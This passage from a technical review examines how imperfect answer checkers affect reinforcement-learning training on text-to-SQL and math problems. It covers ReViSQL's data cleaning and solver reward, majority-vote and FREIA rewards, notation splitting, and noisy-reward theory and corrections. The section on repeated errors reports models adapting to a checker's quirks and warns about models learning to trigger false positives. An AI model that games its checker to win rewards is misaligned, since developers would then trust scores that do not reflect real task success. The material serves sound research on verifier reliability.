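The researchers suspect that the same is true of many queries that fail the ordinary comparison. CSC-SQL and at least eight of the other nine systems failed on 294 questions, about 19% of all the questions. If most of the gold queries for those 294 are wrong, even a perfect system might not score much above 80% overall. But the researchers didn't check the 294 by hand, and some may just be hard.

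A solver can also show that two queries differ by using a database that would never exist in practice. Klopfenstein and colleagues' later tool, SpotIt+, derives rules from example databases and looks for counterexamples that obey them. These counterexamples are more realistic, but the tool can't correct a gold query or clarify an ambiguous question. Zeng and colleagues describe a looser standard for business software, which treats two queries as equivalent if they will most likely give the same results on the data people use. By that standard, some of the solver's rejections would be mistakes.

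### ReViSQL cleans the data first

Zhu and Choi corrected the data before using a solver in training. They sampled about 2,500 questions at random from BIRD's training set and found at least one error in 61.1% of them, close to the 62% that Zhu and Kang found in their sample. They corrected 52.1% of the gold queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the hints that BIRD supplies. They also dropped 1.5% of the questions because the database couldn't answer them. They called the resulting dataset BIRD-Platinum.

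A language model first looked for errors. Of the errors it reported, 90.6% were real, but it found only 24.5% of all the errors, so people did most of the work. One SQL expert investigated each item, then read the model's report and drafted a correction, which a second expert checked. About 16% of the first corrections failed this check, and some items needed four rounds.

The experts checked how each gold query handled ties, duplicates and missing values. They also chose a comparison rule for each question, keeping BIRD's set comparison for most but using a list comparison when the question required results in a particular order. If a question asked for "any two" items, the checker accepted any two from the full list of correct answers.

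Finally, a program checked that each corrected query returned something and that its result differed from the original query's. If either test failed, the item went back to the experts. The second test could discourage experts from fixing mistakes that don't change the result on BIRD's database. Such mistakes are harmless when the checker only compares results, but they can make a solver reject correct queries.

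### A third of rewards went to queries that differed

ReViSQL trains on this cleaned data with a reward that depends only on the result. Zhu and Choi describe a 300-step pilot run with Kimi-K2.6, an open model. Whenever a query's result matched the gold result, they used VeriEQL to check whether the two queries were equivalent. On average, VeriEQL showed that 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the gold query. This share ranged from 28.8% to 38.4% during the run and didn't fall as the model improved.

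In one case, the question required an average over order totals, but the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

Zhu and Choi call the 32.8% a false positive rate, but it is a share of accepted queries. A false positive rate is the share of wrong queries that the checker accepts, so it also depends on how many queries the checker rejects. Suppose that every query VeriEQL separated was wrong, as was every query that result comparison rejected. If 800 of 1,000 queries match the gold result, about 262 of those 800 are wrong. Adding the 200 rejected queries makes 462 wrong ones, so the checker accepted 57% of the wrong queries. If only 500 match, it accepted 164 of 664, or 25%.

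The studies of Spider and BIRD use different denominators too:

| Queries tested | Stricter check | Separated, as a share of all queries | Separated, as a share of accepted queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 systems on Spider | test suites | 6.5% on average | not reported |
| Ten systems on BIRD | solver with up to 5 rows, plus shared counterexamples | 10.2–14.3% | 14.8–20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 during training | solver with up to 2 rows | not reported | 28.8–38.4% |

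The last row has the highest share of accepted queries, which is surprising because a solver limited to two rows should find fewer differences than one limited to five. The corrected gold queries may explain part of this. They handle ties, duplicates and missing values more carefully than the originals, so a simpler query can differ from them in more ways.

The setup may also have produced more false alarms. Zhu and Choi used VeriEQL with only two column types, whole numbers and text, and don't describe rerunning the counterexamples on a real database. They also don't describe changing it to compare sets, as Klopfenstein and colleagues did. If it compared multisets, it would have judged queries different when their results differed only in how often a row appeared, which BIRD's usual comparison ignores.

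The paper counts a query as a false positive whenever VeriEQL showed that it differs from the gold query. Because experts had corrected the data, the finding that 64% of such disagreements came from wrong gold queries probably doesn't apply here. But some wrong gold queries and ambiguous questions must remain, so 32.8% is better read as the rate of disagreement with the gold query. The share of rewarded queries that were wrong is probably lower, though counting differences that appear only with more than two rows would raise it.

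### Using the solver in the reward

ReViSQL-BIRD, the full version of the method, adds the solver's verdict to the reward:

- 0 if the result doesn't match the gold result;
- 0.8 if the result matches but VeriEQL finds a counterexample;
- 1 if the result matches and VeriEQL finds no difference, runs out of time or can't translate the query.

Zhu and Choi chose a small deduction because VeriEQL isn't fully reliable. The reward also includes penalties for ignoring BIRD's hints, such as "sodium-free refers to sodium=0". The model has to restate each hint as a requirement and later confirm that its query meets it. A simple text check deducts 0.1 for each of these two passages that is missing, but it doesn't check whether they are correct.

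The effect of the 0.2 deduction depends on the other queries in the group. Suppose two of eight queries get 1, two get 0.8 and four get 0. Under the plain group formula, their advantages are about +1.21, +0.77 and −0.99. Training therefore still reinforces the 0.8 queries, but less strongly than those that got 1.

If all eight results match but VeriEQL separates four of the queries from the gold query, those four get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. The deduction is the only difference between the rewards, and dividing by the spread magnifies it. Training therefore discourages the separated queries as strongly as it would discourage completely wrong ones in an evenly split group. This helps if the separated queries are wrong, but if the gold query is wrong instead, it pushes the model away from correct queries.

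If VeriEQL distinguishes every matching query from the reference query and the rest of the group gets 0, the deduction has no effect, because the division in the group formula cancels it. The solver therefore can't help with a question on which all the model's matches are coincidences.

Each VeriEQL check could run for up to 30 seconds. Training used 16 queries per question and a batch size of 64. If that means 64 questions, a step produces 1,024 queries, and checking them all would take at most about 8.5 hours on one core. If each check took three seconds, the total would be about 51 minutes on one core, or less than a minute on 64. VeriEQL runs only on queries whose results match, so the total time would usually be lower.

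Other developers leave out the solver. Chen and colleagues, for example, tightened the rules for comparing rows when they trained DualSQL. This is simpler, but it can't detect when a wrong query happens to return the right value in a single cell.

### What improved the final accuracy

Zhu and Choi tested the trained models on two corrected versions of the same 498 BIRD questions. One corrects the questions, hints and gold queries, while the other corrects only the gold queries. The table gives the models' accuracy, in percent, with one answer per question. The first two rows are calculated from differences the paper reports.

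| Training | Only gold queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 81 | about 85 |
| Original BIRD data, full reward | about 74 | about 80 |
| Cleaned data, result comparison only | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Cleaned data, full reward | 91.4 | 93.8 |

Cleaning the data raised accuracy much more than changing the reward did. Replacing the original data with the cleaned data raised accuracy by 17.1 and 13.9 points with the full reward. Replacing result comparison with the full reward added 2.8 and 3.8 points on the cleaned data, or about 14 and 19 of the 498 questions.

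The ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to measure its effect, doesn't show how much the solver alone improved the model, because no run adds only the solver. The last two rows differ in three ways: the solver's deduction, the penalties for ignoring hints, and the instructions for using the hints. A pilot test suggests that the hints accounted for a good part of the gain. Before Zhu and Choi added the penalties, the model failed 33 validation questions, 8 of them because it had ignored a hint. Afterwards it failed 23, only one of them for that reason.

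The final accuracy of 93.8% is close to the human score of 92.96%, but the comparison is only approximate because the human score comes from BIRD's separate test set. When the model wrote 16 answers and chose one from the largest group that returned the same result, it scored 94.2% on the fully corrected questions and 93.0% on the others. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 88.2% and 82.9%. All the models' scores come from comparing results as sets, without the solver, so they may include coincidental matches.

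The comparison also appears to reject some reasonable answers. Zhu and Choi examined 64 failures from the tests with several answers per question, counting a question twice if the model failed both versions. They attributed 44 of them (69%) to ambiguous questions. For example, the gold query for "Fresno schools" looks for schools in Fresno County, while the model's query looked in the city of Fresno. Only 10 failures on each version, about 2% of the questions, were clear mistakes by the model. In 12 of those 20 cases, the model left out a filter that the database required, such as one that removes rows with no school name.

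## How does the checker change the number of distinct answers?

Without a reference answer, a checker can still compare a model's outputs with one another. It merges the outputs it treats as equal, and each resulting group counts as one distinct answer. One wrong comparison can change the result for other outputs too. If the checker fails to merge equal answers, it counts too many distinct answers and splits their votes. If it merges different answers, it counts too few, and unrelated wrong answers can together form a majority.

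### Votes, labels and diversity

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes several outputs for one question and returns the most common answer, which can win with far less than half the votes. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example of how much the result depends on which outputs count as the same answer. Of 20 outputs, 8 are correct, and nine drawn at random vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong outputs all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they give 12 different answers.

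The winning answer can also replace the reference answer in training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses test-time reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 outputs per question, and the most common answer becomes the label. Outputs that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a majority-vote label can be wrong. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to have a different most common answer than a very large sample would. Sampling more outputs helps only with the second problem. It wouldn't help if the checker counts different notations of the correct answer as different answers, because the largest group could then be wrong however many outputs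 the model writes.

Researchers also count distinct answers to measure how varied a model's outputs are. For open-ended problems, for example, *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the average number of distinct answer strings as the number of options a model is choosing between. This works well for AIME, where every answer is an integer, but differences in notation would inflate the count for fractions or sets.

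### How FREIA turns group sizes into rewards

A majority-vote reward uses only the largest group. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this discards the other answers, some of which may be correct. FREIA, a training method from May 2026, uses the size of every group, so its rewards depend even more on how the checker forms them. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, calculate the reward as follows:

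1. Group the outputs. For math, FREIA takes the answer from the box and uses exact string match. For SQL, it runs the queries and groups those that return identical results.
2. Give each distinct answer i a belief weight based on fᵢ, its share of the outputs: wᵢ = fᵢ^α / Σₖ fₖ^α. A larger α gives more weight to the common answers.
3. Calculate the group confidence from the M distinct answers: C = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ is the entropy of the weights. C is close to 0 when the weights are nearly equal, and it is 1 if there is only one answer.
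4. Give each output a consensus reward of 1 if it has the most common answer and 0 otherwise.
5. Give it an exploration reward of tanh(−log wᵢ), which is always between 0 and 1 and is higher for rarer answers.
6. Combine the two: R = C × consensus + (1 − C) × exploration.

FREIA then computes group advantages from R in the usual way and scales them down. When the rewards are lopsided, it shrinks either the positive or the negative advantages more. For example, if a few outputs have much higher rewards than the rest, it shrinks the positive advantages more.

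In the paper's example, five of eight outputs share a wrong answer and the other three share the correct one. With α = 2, the confidence is 0.17. Each wrong output gets a reward of about 0.41 and each correct one about 0.72, whereas a majority vote would give the wrong outputs 1 and the correct ones 0. The formula uses only the group sizes, so if the five were right and the three wrong, the wrong outputs would get 0.72. The reward favours the minority here because the vote is close. With a split of six to two, the larger group would get 0.58 and the smaller one 0.46.

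Huang, Shi and colleagues tested different values of α, different group sizes and fixed mixtures of the two rewards, but they didn't compare checkers, so it is unclear how much their math results depend on exact string match. On each of three small models, FREIA averaged 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than majority-vote rewards across six math tests. This gap is small, since one extra AIME problem out of 30 raises such an average by about 0.6 points.

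### One half, written three ways

The example below derives the effect of notation from the formulas and is not a result that Huang, Shi and colleagues report. Eight outputs give the answers 1/2 twice, 0.5 once, `\frac{1}{2}` once, 3 three times and 7 once. For simplicity, α is 1. In the paper, α = 2 worked best, but α = 1 lowered the average score by only 0.1 to 0.6 points.

Exact string match finds five distinct answers, and the answer 3 wins with three votes. If the checker merges equal values, there are three distinct answers, and the value one half wins with four votes. The group confidence rises only from about 0.07 to 0.11, so exploration determines most of the reward in both cases.

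| Answer | Outputs | Majority vote, strings | Majority vote, merged | FREIA, strings | FREIA, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1/2` | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| `0.5` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| `3` | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| `7` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

When the reward goes to outputs that match the majority answer, merging equivalent answers can change which outputs are rewarded. Suppose the correct answer is one half. Four outputs give it in different forms, such as "1/2" and "0.5", with no form used more than twice, and three outputs give the same wrong answer. String matching rewards the three wrong outputs and none of the four correct ones. Merging the equivalent forms makes one half the majority answer, so the four correct outputs are rewarded instead.

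Under FREIA with string matching, the lone 0.5 gets a reward of 0.90 and each 1/2 gets 0.82, so the rarer notation gets a higher reward although both are the same number. The same happens with α = 2, where the rewards are 0.73 and 0.65.

But merging doesn't clearly improve FREIA's reward in this group. It lowers the reward for one half to 0.65, the lowest of the three answers, because one half is now the most common answer and the confidence is still low. With α = 2, one half would get 0.60, slightly more than the 0.57 for 3, but the single 7 would still get the most. If one half is correct, it gets a higher reward under the string checker's mistaken grouping than it would under accurate grouping.

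The harm is clearer when all eight outputs have the same value, for example when five are written as 1/2 and three as 0.5. If the checker merges them, there is one distinct answer, so every output gets a reward of 1 and every advantage is 0. Under exact string match there are two distinct answers, in the same five-to-three split as the paper's example. With α = 2, each 1/2 then gets a reward of 0.41 and each 0.5 gets 0.72, so training favours decimals for no mathematical reason. A majority-vote reward would favour fractions instead.

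How often a string checker splits equivalent answers into separate groups depends on how consistently a model writes them. A model that always writes `\dfrac{1}{2}` would fail a strict string comparison with the reference `\frac{1}{2}`, but its outputs would still match one another. Measuring how often a checker splits a group therefore requires comparing outputs for the same problem with one another, because the checker's false-negative rate doesn't show this.

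Gui and colleagues tested how different grouping rules affect voting on the same stored outputs. Voting was 54.92% accurate when they grouped answers with Math-Verify and 37.36% when they used the text of the last box. Most of the gap probably comes from extraction, since the box rule failed on 36.5% of outputs. Using the correctness labels to merge all correct answers gave 55.76%, less than a percentage point above Math-Verify. At least on these problems, Math-Verify rarely changed the winner by splitting correct answers into separate groups.

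### Why merging can depend on order

Voting systems often use symbolic comparison to merge equivalent forms such as 1/√3 and √3/3. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) calls this a common solution in mathematics. But a rule that works well for comparing an output with a reference doesn't always divide outputs into clear groups.

Answers fall into clear groups only if equality is transitive, meaning that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Equality with a tolerance isn't transitive. If the checker allows a difference of 0.01, then 2.000 matches 2.008 and 2.008 matches 2.016, but 2.000 and 2.016 differ by 0.016 and don't match. This causes no conflict when there is a reference answer, because the checker compares every output with that same number. Without a reference, the checker needs a rule for whether these three answers form one group or two.

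A simple program takes the outputs in order and compares each with the first member of every existing group. Suppose the eight answers are 2.000, 2.008, 2.016, 2.016, 5, 5, 5 and 7. In that order, 2.000 starts a group and 2.008 joins it, but both copies of 2.016 are too far from 2.000 and form their own group. The answer 5 wins with three votes. If 2.008 comes first, the other three nearby answers all match it, and that group wins with four votes. Changing the order of the outputs has changed the majority label and the rewards.

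One way to remove the effect of order is to merge any two answers connected by a chain of matching pairs, usually with the union-find algorithm. The four nearby answers then always form one group. But a long chain can connect numbers that are far apart, and one mistaken match can merge two large groups. Aggarwal and colleagues found that pairwise verdicts on mathematical expressions weren't transitive either, and they combined union-find with a transitivity threshold before taking the majority vote.

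Another way to group answers is to convert each one to a standard form and compare the forms. Exact string match after clean-up and rounding to two decimals both do this, so their groups don't depend on the order in which answers are compared. But rounding separates 0.504 from 0.506 even though it merges many pairs that are further apart, such as 0.496 and 0.504.

A language model can also group all the answers at once. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) prompts the model to treat 0.75, 3/4, 75% and "three quarters" as the same answer and return the most common answer. This covers notation that a parser might miss, but the model may group the same answers differently if their order changes.

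### False majorities in SQL

Comparing SQL results has the opposite weakness, because wrong queries can return the same thing by coincidence. Suppose a question asks which chess club members entered in 2019, and the correct answer is Ana and Ben. Eight queries give these results:

- Three correct queries return Ana and Ben.
- Four wrong queries return nothing. One misspells the club's name, one filters for the wrong year, one joins the wrong columns and one adds a condition that no student meets.
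- One wrong query returns only Ana.

The four queries contain unrelated mistakes, but they all return an empty result, so the empty result wins the vote. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to these four wrong queries and 0 to the three correct ones. Only the query that returns Ana gets the right reward, 0.

FREIA wouldn't reliably correct this. The group sizes are 4, 3 and 1, as in the merged math example. With α = 1, each empty result gets 0.65, each correct result gets 0.67, and the query that returned only Ana gets 0.86.

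Incorrect SQL queries often return empty results. *MCI-SQL* (2026) treats an empty list or a count of zero as a sign of overly strict filters or a faulty join, and asks the model to revise the query. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) effectively excludes queries with empty results from the vote. In the example, this would let the correct result win, but it also prevents the vote from picking the right answer when that answer is an empty table. FREIA's description of its SQL grouping includes no special rule for empty results.

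Excluding empty results doesn't help when wrong queries agree on a result that isn't empty.

Result comparison can also split correct queries into different groups. *SIRIUS-SQL* warns that differences in column order or column names can separate equivalent results. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) explains that ties can also separate correct queries. If one of the three correct chess club queries returned its columns in a different order, the correct queries would split into groups of two and one, while the four empty results would stay together.

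*SIRIUS-SQL* compares individual cells instead of whole results. A query scores higher if other queries returned the same values in the same positions, so a partly matching result gets some credit. When all results are either identical or completely different, this scoring is equivalent to counting votes.

### Why 37% of labels gave 92% of rewards

A wrong label can still produce some correct rewards. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model, on AIME 2024 and compared the rewards it received with those the true answers would have given. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct, although only 37% of the majority labels were correct.

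A wrong label can still produce the right reward, which is called a "lucky hit". Suppose the true answer is 10, the majority label is 4, and an output gives 25. The output gets 0 because it doesn't match the label, and 0 is also the right reward because 25 is wrong. When the label is wrong, only outputs that match it or give the true answer get the wrong reward. If these are shares m and a of the outputs, the share of wrong rewards is m + a.

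At the start, m + a was small because the model's answers were scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of predictions. If 63% of the labels were wrong and these caused all the wrong rewards (8% of all rewards), then m + a averaged about 13% on the problems with wrong labels, or about 8 of 64 outputs.

The 92% overstates how useful the rewards were, because most of the correct rewards were zeros for wrong answers. If a problem's label is wrong, every output that gets a 1 is also wrong, and each of these outputs gets a larger advantage when fewer outputs match the label. Training still raised the model's accuracy on AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. The share of problems with correct labels started at 37% and rarely exceeded 50%. The final score is close to that share, so the correctly labeled problems may account for most of the gain.

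The lucky hit also depends on having many possible wrong answers. With four answer options, the most common one gets at least a quarter of the votes, so if it is wrong, at least a quarter of the rewards are wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options, and found that it backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. In Zuo and colleagues' main experiments, five of six models improved by only 1.2 to 4.9 points on GPQA Diamond and the sixth got slightly worse, while gains on the math benchmark MATH-500 ranged from 7.0 to 40.3 points.

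### Does the same luck help with SQL?

Wrong SQL results probably cluster more than wrong AIME answers do, even though they aren't limited to four options, because many mistakes lead to an empty table, a zero or a small count. In the chess club example, seven of the eight rewards were wrong. If the four wrong queries had returned four different results, the correct answer would have won and every reward would have been right.

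*ReToolSQL* (2026) assumes the more favourable pattern, in which wrong queries tend to scatter into many small groups. It samples 16 queries, groups them by result and picks one from the largest group. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) gives some support for this assumption. On BIRD's development questions, it found a correlation of 0.954 between the level of agreement in a vote and the accuracy of the result. Large majorities are therefore usually right by BIRD's measure. But that measure also compares results on a single database, so it counts a majority as correct even when its result matches the reference only by coincidence.

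In a more direct test from the FREIA paper, Huang, Shi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on BIRD's questions with several kinds of reward. The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, on the development questions of both collections.

| Reward | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.2 | 43.6 |
| Gold queries | 73.8 | 55.7 |
| Majority vote | 74.0 | 56.0 |
| FREIA | 74.4 | 56.4 |

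Majority-vote rewards worked as well as gold queries here, so the practical result also holds for SQL. This may be partly because BIRD's gold queries contain many errors, which makes the supervised reward a weak baseline.

It is less clear that lucky hits explain the result. The untrained model answered 43.6% of BIRD's questions correctly, compared with 12.9% for the math model on AIME, so more of its majority labels were probably right from the start. Huang, Shi and colleagues don't report label accuracy and reward accuracy separately for SQL. Doing so, and counting empty results separately, would show how often wrong queries form a majority.

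### New solutions that only look new

Notation can also make a model appear to have learned something new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained on final-answer rewards with the models they started from, partly to find out whether training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. A problem looks newly solved if the checker rejects the original model's correct answers because of their form but accepts the form the trained model uses.

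Yang checked 121 physics problems that a trained model had solved at least once while the original model got all eight attempts wrong. With 56 more attempts at each problem, the original model solved 87 of them. Another 22 were no longer solved only by the trained model when Yang sampled both models again. In 9 of the remaining 12, the two models' answers differed only in form, and in the other 3 they differed in the physics.

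The problem was worse for large models. The 32-billion-parameter model solved nine physics problems in at least half of its attempts that its original version never solved, but six of these differed only in form. When Yang regraded rejected physics answers with a more lenient judge, 3% to 6% of those from the smallest models turned out to be correct, compared with 10% to 17% of those from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Notation distorts overall accuracy much less than it distorts the count of rare new solutions. Across 16 pairs of models, regrading reduced the gain in reliability, meaning how often finished answers were right, by about 8%.

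### Counting ways to solve a SQL question

For SQL, the number of distinct results can't measure how many different correct solutions a model can write, because all queries that match the gold result count as one answer. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) instead counts distinct strategies among the accepted queries, based on structural features such as joins, subqueries and sorting. Differences such as table aliases don't count.

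One paper compared ordinary GRPO with methods designed to preserve variety. With 128 attempts per BIRD question, the paper's own method solved 74.8% of the questions at least once, and a competing method, MaxRL, solved 73.7%. But the paper's method found an average of 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question, while MaxRL found 6.2. The usual measure records only whether any attempt succeeded, so it doesn't show this difference.

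Structural counting still relies on the result comparison to decide which queries are correct. A wrong query that matches by coincidence can therefore count as an extra strategy, so a checker with more false positives can make a model look more diverse. One of the paper's examples seems to be such a case. The question asks which element is least numerous in non-carcinogenic molecules. Two of the three example queries count atoms. The third first joins the atoms to a table of connections between them, so it counts an atom once for each connection listed. On a database where the rarest element has many connections, the third query could return a different element from the other two.

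When a question has two valid readings, two different results can both be correct. Moussa and colleagues tested this with AmbiQT, a collection of such questions. One asks for the average earnings across all poker players, in a database that has both individual earnings and a precomputed average, so a query can calculate the average or look it up. The table shows how often 128 attempts included a correct query for each reading.

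| Model | Questions with both readings covered |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0% |
| GRPO | 4.2% |
| Best rival method | 14.2% |
| ELITEREPLAY | 27.0% |

All the trained models had learned from BIRD's gold queries, and a gold query normally represents only one reading. A majority vote has the same limitation, because it rewards the more common reading and treats the other as wrong. *MS-TTRL* (2026), which studies tasks with several valid solutions, notes that most label-free training methods still depend on how often an answer appears. FREIA's exploration reward could help. With α = 2, if five queries follow one reading and three follow the other, the rarer reading gets 0.72 and the common one 0.41. But the reward would also give 0.72 to three wrong answers or three answers in an unusual notation.

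Comparing results can also hide the ambiguity. If the stored average in the poker database is up to date, both queries may return the same number, and the checker would count the two readings as one answer.

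## What do wrong rewards do to training?

A checker that makes random mistakes still rewards correct outputs more than wrong ones on average. If it rejects a share FN of the correct outputs and accepts a share FP of the wrong ones, a correct output earns an average reward of 1 − FN and a wrong one earns FP. The gap between the two averages is

J = 1 − FN − FP

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a checker that decides by coin toss, and negative for a checker that is more likely to accept a wrong output than a correct one.

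A math checker that rejects 14% of correct outputs and accepts 1% of wrong ones has a J of 1 − 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.85. For SQL, suppose the checker never rejects a correct query and accepts half of all queries, and a third of those it accepts are wrong. It then accepts about 25% of the wrong queries, as in the example based on ReViSQL's pilot run, so J is about 0.75. If it accepted 80% of all queries and a third of those were still wrong, it would accept about 57% of the wrong queries, and J would drop to 0.43.

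### From the reward gap to the speed of learning

GRPO divides the checker's rewards by their standard deviation, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct outputs therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ rather than J. The table applies this formula to a perfect checker and to two checkers that both have a J of 0.85.

| Share of outputs that are correct | Perfect checker | Rejects 14% of correct, accepts 1% of wrong | Rejects 1% of correct, accepts 14% of wrong |
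|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.90 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.04 | 2.90 |

At the same J, false positives do more damage than false negatives on hard problems and less on easy ones. For example, if only 10 of 100 outputs are correct, a checker that accepts 14% of wrong outputs will accept about 13 wrong ones, more than all the correct outputs.

Rad and colleagues then follow the share p of outputs that are wrong as training goes on:

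dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p shrinks towards 0. If J is 0, p doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, the model comes to produce mostly wrong outputs. They conclude that as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. By their rule of thumb, a J of 0.5 doubles the number of steps, so training would take about 18% more steps with the math checker above than with a perfect one, and about 33% more with the SQL check.

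That rule understates the harm false negatives do late in training. In the same analysis, the share of wrong outputs after t training steps falls as 1/t² when the checker never rejects a correct output, but only as 1/t when it sometimes does. With false negatives, training for ten times as many steps therefore cuts the remaining errors by a factor of 10 instead of 100. A perfect checker gives a single wrong output in a group of correct ones a very large negative advantage, but false negatives give some correct outputs the same zero reward, which makes that advantage smaller.

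Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by flipping rewards at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks for two passes through the data. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But two passes leave little time for training with noisy rewards to catch up with training on clean ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached 20.8% with clean rewards. With a J of 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. The lower score with false positives fits the first row of the table, since this model solved few of its tasks.

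*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a similar shortfall in math. The experiment used two small Qwen2.5 models trained on grade-school problems, with some correct answers deliberately marked wrong and some wrong answers marked correct. Using extra computation to generate more outputs per problem did not close the accuracy gap. The experiment didn't add training steps, so it doesn't rule out that much longer training would close the gap. On a fixed budget, such errors are still likely to lower the final score.

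### Real errors repeat

The J formula assumes that every correct output has the same chance of rejection and every wrong output the same chance of acceptance, on every problem and at every stage of training. Real checkers' errors depend on the particular output. For example, a string checker that rejects `\dfrac{1}{2}` once will reject it every time.

An average can hide differences between problems. Suppose a checker is perfect on 86 of 100 equally difficult problems but rejects every correct output on the other 14, because their reference answers use a notation that the model never writes. The false-negative rate is 14% overall and the average J is 0.86. But J is 1 on the 86 problems and 0 on the other 14, so training on those 14 will not teach the model anything directly, however long it continues.

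A wrong reference answer can make J negative for its problem. Suppose three of eight outputs are correct, three give the same wrong answer as the reference, and two give other wrong answers. The checker rejects all the correct outputs and accepts three of the five wrong ones, so J = 1 − 1 − 0.6 = −0.6. Training pushes the model towards the wrong answer on this problem even if J averages 0.9 over the dataset.

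Models can also adapt to a consistent error. Gupta and Joshi cite one model that learned to append a box so that Math-Verify would read its answer, and another that switched to Chinese when the checker rejected English. These models were avoiding false negatives, which is mostly harmless. Learning to trigger false positives is more dangerous, and the J formula doesn't cover it.

### What false negatives cost

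Xu and colleagues measured how much rejecting correct answers hurts training by comparing runs with and without a second check. Both runs used 5,000 difficult problems that had previously produced false negatives. In one run, Prime Verifier alone set the reward. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model called TinyV rechecked every answer that Prime Verifier rejected and could restore the reward. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

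| Model and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 | 51.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 | 54.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 | 59.97 |

The averages rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points, and TinyV added only 6% to the training time. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, 250 questions that the researchers collected because their answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for the math model. The 1.6 comes mostly from a 4.8-point gain on AMC, which is about four questions.

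The small gains on the other three tests may be partly due to how they were graded. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, but Prime Verifier graded the other three. If training with TinyV let a model write answers in forms that Prime Verifier rejects, some of its correct answers would have been marked wrong. However, the researchers chose training problems prone to false negatives, so training on a typical dataset would probably produce smaller gains.

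In their training logs, Prime Verifier found no correct output for about 50% of the problems early in training, compared with 35% according to labels from stronger language models. The loss comes from the difference. For about 15% of problems, every output got 0 and the model learned nothing, although it had found the answer at least once. The gap narrowed later, as the model began to solve most problems several times per group.

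A third pair of runs used 5,000 problems with answers that are easy to check, such as plain numbers. Those models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, below the models trained on the harder-to-check problems with Prime Verifier alone. The two problem sets differ in other ways, but the result suggests that dropping every problem the checker might misjudge also hurts performance.

Other attempts to accept correct answers that had been rejected have helped about as much or less. Gupta and Joshi report that the combined checker of Huang and colleagues produced a gain of 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. They report a gain of only 0.8 points from a trained judge, even though it is far more accurate than Math-Verify.

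### Correcting for a known error rate

Instead of rechecking individual answers, a developer can estimate the checker's error rates and adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two such adjustments. The "backward" correction replaces the observed reward r with a value that equals the true reward on average, which under the J model is

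corrected reward = (r − FP) / J

For the SQL check above, an accepted query gets a reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1 and a rejected one gets −0.25/0.75 = −1/3. The check accepts a quarter of the wrong queries, so a wrong query gets 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0 on average, as it should, while a correct query always gets 1.

This corrects only the average, so an individual wrong query that passes still gets the full reward. Dividing by J also magnifies chance variation, tenfold if J is 0.1. Gupta and Joshi point out that the adjustment has to come after the group formula, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread would cancel it.

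The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate. A small language model can estimate that rate during training by rechecking some of the answers the rules reject (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi). Cai and colleagues found that both corrections beat uncorrected training, and that the forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. When the researchers made the checker reject certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the checker's natural errors, the gain over a plain rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points, about the same as TinyV's.

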